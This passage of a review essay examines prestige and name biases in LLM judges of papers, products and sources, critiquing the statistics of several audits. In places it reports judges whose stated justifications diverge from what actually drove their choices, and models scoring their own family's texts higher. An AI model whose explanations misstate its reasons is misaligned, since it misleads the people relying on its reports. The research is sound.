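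The chi-square test does not use the order of the quartiles, and it assumes that the three sets of decisions concern different papers, although they concern the same ones. Counting how many papers moved up and how many moved down when the label changed would be more sensitive.

Shen and colleagues also call the effects negligible because Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1, was at most about 0.10. But V can be that low even when labels considerably change a model's judgments. In a table of this shape, V could be 0.10 for a model that placed 42% of papers in the top half under a prestigious label, 33% with no label and 25% under an obscure one.

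The task and the labels also made an effect harder to find. The models chose the correct quartile for only 25% to 35% of the papers, and random guessing would get 25%. Walter Reed is a well-known military medical research institute, so the contrast between it and NIH is much weaker than the contrast between Harvard and an invented college.

### Why the audits disagree

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (*Who Pays for Open Review?*, 2026) also used ICLR 2026 submissions but found a much larger effect than Alharbi did. They gave newer models 600 papers whose author was described either as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" or as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. The next table compares their results with those of other swap tests, converted to a ten-point scale where necessary. Each gap is the score with the prestigious cue minus the score with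 the obscure one.

| Experiment | LLM judges | Prestige cue | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral-Large | Affiliation | 0.06 and 0.05 |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 | Name and affiliation | About 0.01 to 0.19 |
| Howell and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Name and affiliation | 0.08 as editor, 0.04 as reviewer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 | Description of the author's career | 0.2 to 0.6 |
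| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Description of the author's career | No rise |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, GPT 5.1 | Sentence about the institution's standing | 1.06 and 0.88 |

Experiments that only named an institution found gaps of less than 0.2 points, whatever they concluded. The gaps were usually larger when experiments told the model how prestigious the author or institution was. Wang and colleagues put this information in the system prompt, which normally contains instructions, so the models may have treated it as something they were supposed to use and given it more weight than a line on a title page.

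The judges and the cues changed together, so the table cannot show which mattered more. Most of the newer models responded strongly, so prestige effects are probably not confined to weak models. GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception, and testing it with the system-prompt sentence would show whether it is insensitive to prestige cues in general.

The amount of text the models read seems to matter less. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the average gap was 0.39 points when the models read only the abstract, and 0.32 both when they also read the introduction and when they read the full paper. These figures are less exact than they look, because a separate comparison of prompts found a gap of 0.18 for what should be the same abstract-and-introduction setup.

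The scoring scale can hide an effect if it leaves the judge no room to express a preference. This happened in AlDahoul and colleagues' pilot, where the judge gave blanket approvals, and in the ICLR 2025 test, where whole-number ratings were tied but soft ratings showed preferences.

Similar gaps led to different conclusions because the sample sizes differed. Howell and colleagues had enough trials to distinguish a gap of 0.08 from chance for their ten papers. Alharbi's audit found an only slightly smaller gap of 0.06 but had far fewer reviews.

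Even a convincing null result for printed affiliations would not rule out other effects of an author's identity on scores. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* cites a study in which ChatGPT, given no author details, still slightly favoured papers with male first authors relative to proxies for expert scores.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

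A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and test whether the data rule out larger effects in either direction. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) uses the standard version, two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, an effect counts as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

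In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), human raters compared 250 pairs of texts on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. Every average was within 0.06 of 3, and no difference was significant. Because a non-significant difference doesn't prove equal quality, the study also tested the averages for equivalence, using a margin of 0.30 chosen in advance, and all of them passed.

If s was 0.5, the 90% interval for the gap Alharbi found with Qwen2.5-VL runs from about 0 to 0.12 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 but not one with a margin of 0.1. If the true gap were 0.05, an experiment would need about 620 papers to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap was smaller than 0.1. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which develops tests for whether LLMs can replace human annotators, similarly reports that testing for equivalence takes substantially more items than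 testing only that the model is no worse.

The choice of margin is therefore crucial. *Relative Bias* (2025) bases it on how much a set of baseline models differ from one another. A swap test could similarly base it on how much a judge's ratings differ between equally prestigious universities, but an erratic judge would then get a wider margin and pass more easily.

The same number of points can matter much more for one judge than for another, and a margin based on decisions avoids this problem. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini's editor penalty of 0.8 points out of 100 was only 0.08 standard deviations. GPT-4o's scores for the finance papers were so close together that 0.8 points would be a third of a standard deviation. That is enough to move a paper from the middle of the ranking past about an eighth of the others.

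## Choosing which paper to recommend

A judge that scores papers one at a time can give two of them the same rating. If it has to recommend only one, even a slight preference for a famous venue can decide the result. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this kind of choice.

The study used 1,250 computer-science papers on 25 topics, with ten research questions written for each topic. For every question, a model received ten papers and had to recommend the one that best answered it, with a short justification. Three of the ten came from the topic's most cited papers, three from a middle tier and two from a low tier, and the other two were recent ones, from 2024 to 2026. The model received each paper's title, abstract, venue, citation count, authors and affiliations, along with each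 author's h-index. An h-index of 20 means that the author has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

Three of the models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all run without extended reasoning. They are closer to the leading models of late 2026 than most of the judges in earlier experiments were. The other five were small open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters.

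Each set of ten papers came in three versions, with the titles, abstracts and order unchanged. The first had the true metadata. The second swapped metadata between highly cited and little-cited papers. In one set, a sentiment analysis paper from NAACL, a leading language-processing conference, had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167. It swapped metadata with a paper from an obscure venue that had 60 citations and a highest author h-index of 7. The third inflated the metadata of mid-tier papers, raising one paper's citations from 22 to 110 and its highest author h-index from 4 to 77.

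### How often the recommendation changed

Swapping the metadata changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and inflating it changed 21.7%. Both figures are averages across three prompts, two of which included an instruction to ignore prestige. With the neutral prompt alone, the swap changed 44.2% of the recommendations.

| Model | Changed by swap | Changed by inflation | Difference in points | Inflated papers picked, relative to chance |
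|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 | 1.10 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended different papers from the same set 37% of the time. Switching between the two models therefore changed the recommendation more often than swapping the metadata did.

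DeepSeek-R1's figures are the least reliable. The software that extracted the answers took the first whole number from 1 to 10 in each response. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the first number may not be its recommendation.

### The missing repeat-run baseline

Jinadu and colleagues ran every model at its default settings, which normally leave some randomness in the choice of words. They never repeated a prompt to measure how often the recommendation changes by chance. Their significance test compares the flip rates with zero, but even a model unaffected by prestige would have a flip rate above zero because of this randomness.

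Chance alone could produce flip rates this large. A model that departs from its usual pick in only 13% of runs would have roughly the same flip rate as GPT-5.4. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmful requests and found that Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Refusing a request is a different task from choosing among ten papers, so these figures are only a rough guide to how large the noise might be.

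Chance affects both comparisons, so the repeat-run baseline is unlikely to be much higher than the 21.7% for the inflated sets, unless inflating the metadata made the models' choices steadier. If the baseline is no higher than 21.7%, at least 17.5 of the 39.2 points come from the swap. The same reasoning gives at least 10 points for GPT-5.4 and 28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Those 17.5 points show that the metadata mattered, but not that prestige did, because changing a name can alter a choice even if the name carries no prestige. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose papers to cite from real titles and abstracts with invented authors and random years. Repeated runs of GPT-5 mini on the same material produced preferences that correlated at 0.993. When the researchers replaced only the invented surnames and years, the correlation fell to 0.938,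 mostly because of the surnames. A fairer baseline for the swap would come from exchanging metadata between equally prestigious papers, much as the ICLR test can compare MIT with TU Munich.

### Separating content from metadata

The share of recommendations each group of papers received is better evidence than the flip rate, because chance makes individual choices vary but does not, on average, move recommendations from one group to another.

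| | Top tier | Middle tier | Low tier | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of picks, true metadata | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Share of picks, swapped metadata | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of picks, inflated metadata | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Highly cited papers may answer the questions better, so the 52.1% share for top-tier papers is not by itself evidence of bias. But their share fell by 19.6 points when they lost their metadata, and the share for low-tier papers that received impressive metadata rose by 8.4 points.

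These shares allow a rough estimate of how much content and metadata each contributed. With true metadata, a top-tier paper was 2.94 times as likely to be picked as a low-tier one. After the swap, it was only 1.07 times as likely. Suppose that a top-tier paper's content multiplies its relative chance by c, and that top-tier metadata multiplies it by m. Before the swap the two work together, and afterwards they work against each other:

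c × m = 2.94

c ÷ m = 1.07

The solution is c ≈ 1.8 and m ≈ 1.7, so the metadata mattered almost as much as the titles and abstracts. Each set had three top-tier papers but only two low-tier ones to swap metadata with. If the third top-tier paper kept its own metadata, the true m is higher. The estimate also averages over all eight models and three prompts, and the three frontier models probably relied on metadata less.

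Part of c may also be due to prestige. The titles stayed the same, so a model could recognize a famous paper even when its listed venue and citation count were false. That might help explain why the swap changed only 15.7% of recommendations on attention mechanisms, a topic with some very well-known papers, but 57.8% on text summarization. Each topic had only ten questions, though, so the differences between topics may have other causes.

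### The direction of the changes

If models follow prestige, the recommendations that change should move towards papers with more prestigious metadata. Jinadu and colleagues tested this by giving each paper an authority score from 0 to 1. After a swap, 40.9% of the changes went to a higher-scoring paper, compared with 68.2% after inflation. They conclude that inflation drew recommendations towards higher-scoring papers, while the swap changed them in no consistent direction.

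The 40.9% is hard to reconcile with the shares in the table, which show models switching away from papers that had lost their good metadata. The way Jinadu and colleagues scored the changes may explain this. They use the new pick's score in the altered set, but don't specify whether the old pick's score comes from before or after the alteration.

If the comparison uses a score from before the metadata swap, the test can miss the behaviour it is meant to detect. In the sentiment-analysis example, the NAACL paper scores 0.912 with its true metadata, and the obscure paper scores 0.912 after receiving that metadata. The score has followed the metadata from one paper to the other, but the test counts a tie because the two numbers are equal. The published percentages imply about 90 ties after swaps and almost none after inflation, as this reading would predict.

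The same scoring would exaggerate how strongly inflated papers attract the model. Inflation raised one mid-tier paper's score from 0.373 to 0.737. Suppose a model switches by chance between this paper and a rival that scores 0.5. A switch to the paper goes from 0.5 to the inflated 0.737, and a switch away from it goes from the original 0.373 to 0.5, so both count as upward. This makes 50% the wrong chance baseline for either result. Repeat runs scored in the same way would give the right baseline.

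By another measure, inflation seems to have had little effect. Models picked inflated papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, a lift of 1.06. Nearly all of the excess comes from Qwen 2.5, which picked them 36.5% of the time. The other seven models averaged 25.7%, and the three frontier models picked inflated papers slightly less often than chance. Jinadu and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the overall lift, but a simple test on roughly 5,970 recommendations gives a p-value of about 0.008, and even that test treats answers to the same 250 questions as independent.

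Random choice is also a poor comparison, because models chose mid-tier papers less often than chance even before inflation, so a lift below 1 could still be an improvement. It is more useful to compare the same papers before and after inflation. The whole middle tier gained only two percentage points, from 20.8% to 22.8%, which suggests a small average effect. However, Jinadu and colleagues describe the inflated sets inconsistently. They refer to a single inflated paper in each set of ten, which would make the chance level 10%, but a chance level of 25.6% implies two or three.

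### The weight of each cue

The authority score combines five cues, each scaled from 0 to 1 within its topic:

authority = 0.353 × venue + 0.292 × median h-index + 0.187 × highest h-index + 0.137 × citations + 0.031 × affiliation

The weights come from a separate pilot with three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on five of the topics. The pilot paired the same title and abstract with metadata from different papers, and a logistic regression estimated how much each cue changed the chance of a recommendation. Each final weight is the average of the size of the cue's coefficient and the cue's contribution to the regression's fit.

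Venue was the strongest single cue in all three models, and Jinadu and colleagues call it the dominant signal. But two of the other cues describe the authors' h-indices, and their combined weight of 0.479 is larger than venue's, so an author's record might matter more than the venue.

None of the effects was large. A venue score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of a recommendation by about 1.24, which would raise a 7.3% chance (the average in the pilot) to about 8.9%. The five cues together gave a McFadden R² of 0.033, where 0 means that the predictors do not improve the fit. The weights describe how the cues compare with each other, so venue's weight of 0.353 does not mean that it decided 35% of the recommendations.

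Affiliation had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.026), but the weighting uses only the size of each coefficient, so affiliation still received a small positive weight in the score. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that their result "negates the common assumption" that institutional prestige drives bias in language models. This conclusion is too strong for several reasons.

The regression measures what affiliation adds when the model can already see the venue, the citations and every author's h-index. In the experiments by Howell and colleagues, the university was the only guide to an invented author's record, so a model had more reason to rely on it. When the model can see the real record, it has less to infer from the university, so a cue that has a large effect on its own can have almost none alongside other information.

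The choice of models also matters. In the ICLR swap test, Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest university effect of the nine judges. In both experiments, an author's publication record affected its judgments more than the university did. Nobody has estimated these effects for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and their order may be different in those models.

Jinadu and colleagues also tried to test whether recognizable authors carry extra weight. They added a sixth predictor that sorted papers into five bands by the highest h-index among their authors. The bands can show whether the effect of the h-index is uneven, but not whether a model recognizes an author's name, because two papers with a highest h-index of 75 fall in the same band even if only one has a famous author.

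### Instructions to ignore prestige

The neutral prompt asked for the paper that "best addresses the query". The mild version added an instruction to judge only technical contribution, method and relevance, and not to consider author fame, institution, h-index or citations. The strong version added a "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION" to ignore all prestige signals and judge solely by the abstract. Averaged over the models, the swap changed 44.2% of recommendations with the neutral prompt, 41.9% with the mild version and 31.4% with the strong one.

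The next table gives the rates by model, rounded to whole numbers. The rates for the strong instruction are calculated from each model's average over all three prompts.

| Model | Neutral | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 32% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49% | 43% | 34% |
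| Mistral 7B | 52% | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 65% | 51% |

The mild instruction raised the flip rate in all three frontier models, by an average of 3.9 points (p = 0.02). None of the three increases was significant alone, and the models answered the same questions, so the evidence that the instruction backfired is modest. It might have made the models rely more on prestige or choose less consistently from run to run. Telling these explanations apart would require repeat runs.

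The wording is another possible reason for the weak result. The strong instruction mentions venues, which had the largest single weight in the pilot, but the mild one doesn't. The strong instruction may have worked better because it mentions venues or because it is more emphatic. Adding venues to the mild instruction would help to show which.

The strong instruction reduced the flip rate by 12.9 points to 31.4%. Jinadu and colleagues treat the remaining flips as bias that prompting failed to remove, but some are probably noise. The same instruction barely reduced the rate of changes after metadata inflation, from 21.8% to 21.0%. They infer that prompts help against swapped metadata but not inflated metadata. But if most of the changes after inflation were due to chance, an instruction about prestige would have had little bias to remove.

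Subtracting the inflation rate from the swap rate gives 22.4 points with the neutral prompt and 10.4 with the strong instruction. By this rough measure, the instruction removed more than half of the swap's additional effect, while the raw flip rate fell by 29%.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

With the neutral prompt, 31.6% of the justifications mentioned a mark of authority. The mild instruction cut this to 13.4% and the strong one to 7.6%. The strong instruction reduced mentions by 24.0 points but changed recommendations by only 12.9. Jinadu and colleagues call this difference a "say-do gap" and warn that anyone who checks only a model's explanations will underestimate its bias.

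The warning is sensible, but the size of the gap is not very informative. The flip rate includes changes due to chance that no instruction about prestige could remove, while the mention rate could fall to zero. The instructions also asked for different explanations. The strong version told the model to justify its choice "based exclusively on the research content", so fewer mentions of prestige show that it followed this request.

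Mentions came from a search for certain words and phrases. Citations made up 38.3% of them, words such as "impactful" 27.7%, and the paper's recency 14.3%. However, "impactful" can describe a paper's methods rather than its reputation. Venues, h-indices and institutions each accounted for less than 3%, although venue and h-index had the largest weights in the pilot. Even if the count were perfect, a reader could not tell from the explanations which cues had mattered most.

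Among individual models, mentions of authority were also only loosely related to flip rates. GPT-5.4 mentioned authority in 8.3% of its justifications and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17.5%, but their flip rates were close, at 22.4% and 24.8%. In the ICLR test, QwQ's disclaimers about affiliation also conflicted with its ratings.

### References from memory

A model asked to suggest references without a list of candidates has to rely on what it learned in training. The prompt doesn't include citation counts, but models still tend to suggest famous papers.

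In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) used 166 machine-learning papers that first appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. They removed the reference lists, left numbered markers in the introductions, and had GPT-4 suggest a reference for each marker. About 64% of its suggestions matched real papers, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen. The gap remained after controls for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed similar patterns, though both may have seen the papers in training.

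This could reflect memory as much as preference. A model can reproduce a reference correctly only if it has learned it, and famous papers appear in many more documents. When GPT-4 invented a reference, the human authors had usually cited a less famous paper. Invented papers have no citations to count, so the comparison leaves out many of the cases in which GPT-4 failed to name an obscure paper.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 274,951 references for 10,000 papers from many fields. Of these references, 116,939 matched existing records. About 90% of the matches were in the top 10% of papers by citations for their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, which was more than twice the share of the human authors' references.

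To check whether missing records explained the gap, the researchers compared the GPT-4o references that existed with an equal number of the most cited references from the same paper's human list. GPT-4o's were still more highly cited, so it was not just recalling the famous part of a typical human list. Better memory of famous papers is still a likely cause, though, because GPT-4o could also be replacing obscure references with famous ones it remembered.

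Newer models also tend to cite highly cited papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), the median citation count of real references from ten models ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,133 for GPT-5 nano. But the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, so the high counts partly reflect what the user requested.

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by hiding citation sentences in 1,746 language-processing papers and having six models fill them in. The models saw the surrounding sentences and the number of references needed, and were not asked for influential work. GPT-5.1 chose papers that were 3.59 times as highly cited as those the human authors chose for the same kind of citation. The difference was largest when the sentence supported a claim and much smaller when it criticized or contrasted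 with earlier work. In those critical or contrasting sentences, two older models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose papers with fewer citations than the humans did.

Models' choices converge even when they are given real papers to choose from and don't have to recall references. Alemohammad and colleagues gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers on one topic, with venues and citation counts hidden, and let them cite up to ten. The most popular tenth of the papers received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with 16% under random choice. Eight human experts who completed some of the same tasks did not concentrate their citations in this way, though one of them completed most of those tasks. Rewording the titles and abstracts hardly changed which papers GPT-5 mini chose most often, so it was not just matching familiar phrases. It may have learned which ideas get cited, or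 it may favour papers about a field's core methods, which the models chose more often than applied work.

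## Company, product and source names

A highly cited paper may be better than an obscure one, so a model that picks it isn't necessarily responding to its fame. Consumer products allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can give them the same specifications and change only the brand. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) ran this test with skincare products on GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each list had one product from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands, all with the same active ingredients, price, customer rating and number of reviews. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

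Even a weak preference could produce a perfect record, since the models had to recommend one product and had little but the name to go on. A better measure of the preference's strength is how much better an unknown brand has to be before the models recommend it.

### When the unknown brand is better

Chu and Hou next set a single invented brand against the real one. With identical specifications, the invented brand won 4% to 6% of the time. A customer rating 0.1 stars higher raised this to 64%, and clearly better specifications raised it to 97%. They estimate that a 0.075-star advantage would produce an even split, but they tested nothing between 0 and 0.1 stars, so the estimate comes from drawing a straight line between those two results.

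The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Larger rating advantages raised Claude's figure to at most about 42%. Chu and Hou conclude that a small advantage is enough to end the real brand's dominance, but with Claude no rating advantage was enough on its own.

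They also report that the brand explained 1.2% of the variance in how the models ranked products, while the specifications explained 82.4%. Those shares depend on how widely the specifications varied, and the experiment included very good and very bad products. Among products of medium quality, a real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and an invented one 5.6, so the brand made a difference of about four places when the specifications didn't decide the ranking.

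The models may have favoured familiar brands or avoided unfamiliar ones. Chu and Hou argue against a general distrust of invented names, partly because such a small advantage overcame it. They also found that Anker, a maker of charging cables, was harder to beat than the battery brand Duracell, although both faced invented rivals. These results count against a strong, uniform distrust, but a better rating would also outweigh a mild one. Adding a real but little-known brand would help to separate the two explanations.

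Invented evidence also helped the unknown brands. When Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical but added a made-up clinical trial to the unknown product's description, that product won 73% of the time. The models could not check the trial, and a judge reading an abstract often can't check the evidence it reports either.

Older models favoured big brands only in some situations. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, found that GPT-4o and three small open-weight models linked positive words more with global brands than with local ones. But when a user named their country and asked for either a global or a local brand at the same price, GPT-4o recommended the local one 75% of the time. Electronics were an exception, where it recommended the global brand 98% of the time.

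### Journals attached to the same abstract

Journal names can affect a model's choice in a similar way. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, all small or from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model chose seminar reading from two ChatGPT-written paraphrases of the same title and abstract, each labelled with a different journal or conference. The fifty venues were the ten highest-ranked in each of five fields.

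The models' preference for a journal or conference depended on the paper's topic, not only on the venue's fame. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of the time on medical papers but only 19% on computer-vision papers. The models also preferred ACL, a language-processing conference, for papers on language, and CVPR, a computer-vision conference, for papers on vision.

A venue's name indicates both its standing and its subject. A medical journal is unlikely to publish a computer-vision paper, so its low share for such a paper may be a reaction to the odd combination, as with Savannah State and a whole-brain recording in the ICLR test. Comparing a prestigious and a non-prestigious venue in the same field would reduce this problem.

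Some rankings are harder to explain by subject. PNAS and *Nature Human Behaviour* ranked well in every field, which may be reasonable for journals with a wide scope. But *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist translation conference for papers about language. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on perceived prestige or lacked information about the conference.

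When Khan and colleagues replaced the venue's name with its h5-index, a citation measure covering the last five years, the models consistently favoured the higher number. They were less consistent about news outlets' ages and follower counts. Describing an outlet as "K years old" sometimes had a different effect from describing it as "established in year Y", even though both gave the same information.

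Khan and colleagues also tested an instruction not to be biased, but only on news articles. The instruction had little effect and sometimes strengthened the models' existing preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Whether it would work better for journals is unknown.

### Websites in real searches

Search results differ in many ways at once, unlike the paraphrased abstracts, which were equal by design. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve models that ran their own web searches and selected results for a user. Most were inexpensive or open-weight, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The 4,822 requests were for products, hotels and research papers.

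A separate LLM judge, which could not see the website, checked which of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, rotating each list so that every result appeared once in every position. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which turns many pairwise wins and losses into one score per item, to give each website a preference score. A score of +10 means that the agent selects the site's results about 10 percentage points more often than those of an average site.

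In every domain, all twelve agents preferred some websites and avoided others. For research papers, scores ranged from +16 to +34 for the preprint site arXiv and from −38 to −21 for Reddit.

Song and colleagues also compared pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other. The next table shows how often the agent chose the weaker result when it selected only one of the two. The figures are medians across the models, except for the last row, which is an average from a separate relabelling experiment.

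| | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker result from a preferred site, better one from an avoided site | 82.5% | 65% | 64.5% |
| Both results from neutral sites | 19.5% | 19% | 18% |
| Weaker result from an avoided site, better one from a preferred site | 1% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Gain from showing a preferred site's label instead of an avoided one's | 39 points | 11 points | 14 points |

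Across all three domains, the median in the first row is 68%. Part of the striking contrast with the third row comes from the method, because Song and colleagues used the same runs to decide which sites an agent preferred and to count how often those sites' weaker results won. If a site's results have some advantage that the list of requirements leaves out, the site will look preferred and its weaker results will also tend to win.

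In the searches for papers, arXiv has an obvious advantage of this kind, because the user asked for a paper. The instructions for listing a request's requirements excluded "is a paper", on the grounds that every answer would be one. But the agents searched the whole web, and their results included Reddit threads and YouTube videos. A thread about the right topic could therefore meet as many of the listed requirements as an arXiv paper. An agent that picks arXiv in such a case may be doing what the user wanted.

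### Hiding and relabelling the source

Song and colleagues tested the effect of a website's name more directly by hiding site names and web addresses from eleven of the agents. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the eleven agents, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of this change, so removing a publisher's name from the text while leaving the link visible would do little to reduce the effect.

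They then ran a swap test on pairs of results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. They switched the site names and left the titles and text unchanged. For papers, a preferred site's name raised the chance of selection by 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model, with an average of 14. If the agent always picks one of the two, a 14-point gap means it picks the result with the preferred name 57% of the time and the other 43%. This preference is much weaker than the 64.5% in the table might suggest.

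The labels still differ in more than prestige, since the agent can infer that a result with an arXiv address is probably a paper and that one with a Reddit address probably isn't. Two publishers of similar work would make a better comparison.

University websites offer a little evidence. The published list of sites the agents disagreed on includes three American universities. Qwen 3.5 favoured pages from UC San Diego while GPT-5.4 nano avoided them, Gemini 3.7 Flash favoured Brown while GPT-5.6 Luna avoided it, and two other Qwen models disagreed about Michigan. But these sites rarely appeared in the searches, and university pages include course notes as well as papers.

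Another experiment shows one way such preferences can arise. Song and colleagues invented shopping sites with names such as Kelto and Varnis and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the one that better met the request. When one site supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose its products 70% to 75% of the time, even when the alternative was just as good. When each site supplied the better product half the time, the models showed almost no preference. A model could similarly learn to favour famous laboratories if their papers usually won the comparisons in its training data, even if they deserved every win.

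Missing information seems to strengthen the effect. Some products were listed without a price, and agents justified choosing a preferred site by reasoning that it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling agents that the website had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. If models that judge research behave similarly, they will treat a paper that omits its number of test runs more generously when it comes from a trusted laboratory. Supplying the number should then reduce the bias more than telling the model to ignore the laboratory.

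### People and AI products in a filename

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested three models much closer to the leading ones of late 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models scored the writing in four pieces that Popov had written and never put online: an exam answer, a teaching assignment, an overview of junior chess in Wales and part of a popular book. Each piece was scored from 0 to 10 under a neutral filename and under names such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude". Each model scored every combination of text and filename 152 times.

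Popov reports the results as contrasts between groups of labels. The next table converts them into average changes from the neutral filename.

| Model | Sergey | Chen | Model's own family | Rival AI products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

Claude gave higher scores when the filename named any author than when it named nobody. Popov describes Claude as preferring texts labelled as AI-written to those labelled as human-written, but that comparison counted the neutral filename, which named nobody, as human. Compared with the human label "Sergey" alone, the AI labels made almost no difference on average.

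All of these average shifts are smaller than 0.3 points. Fame alone does not explain them, since Sergey and Chen are not famous names and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are among the best-known AI products. A product name in this position also suggests that an AI wrote the text, which may raise or lower a judge's score for reasons unrelated to the product's reputation.

Shifts on individual texts were also much larger than the averages. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but the book extract 0.56 points lower. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen than under Sergey, but the book extract 0.35 points lower. All scores in the experiment fell between 2.5 and 6.8, so these shifts matter more than they would if the models had used the whole scale.

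The label's effect also depended on how the text reached the model. OpenRouter, the service Popov used to access the models, removed the filenames, so Popov put them in the prompt. In a small follow-up with Claude and the exam answer, the "Claude" label raised the score by 0.69 points in the original setup and by 0.01 when the text went through a different tool, but lowered it by 0.28 when Claude opened an uploaded file. Results from an audit that puts labels in the prompt may therefore not hold when a journal uploads a PDF.

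Four texts are too few to tell whether such shifts come from the label itself or from a particular combination of label and text, so Popov ran a second study on 90 texts that the three companies' models had written. This time, all three judges scored texts lower under AI labels than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. The part of the label effect that was the same for every text made up about 63% of the variance due to labels in GPT and Gemini but only 18% in Claude. For Claude, a label's average effect would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on any one document.

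The second study also found differences unrelated to labels. Under a neutral filename, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini scored its own family's 0.55 points higher, while Claude scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. The GPT and Gemini effects are several times the average effect of an AI label, and removing the filename would not eliminate them.

### AI companies and their products

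Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an LLM judge scores a paper higher when only the name of the company behind it, or of the product it studies, is changed to a well-known one. Macharla Vasu et al. and Howell et al. changed the university on a manuscript, not the company. Human reviewers at WSDM 2017 did favour authors at large technology companies, but that study left the real authors' names on the papers.

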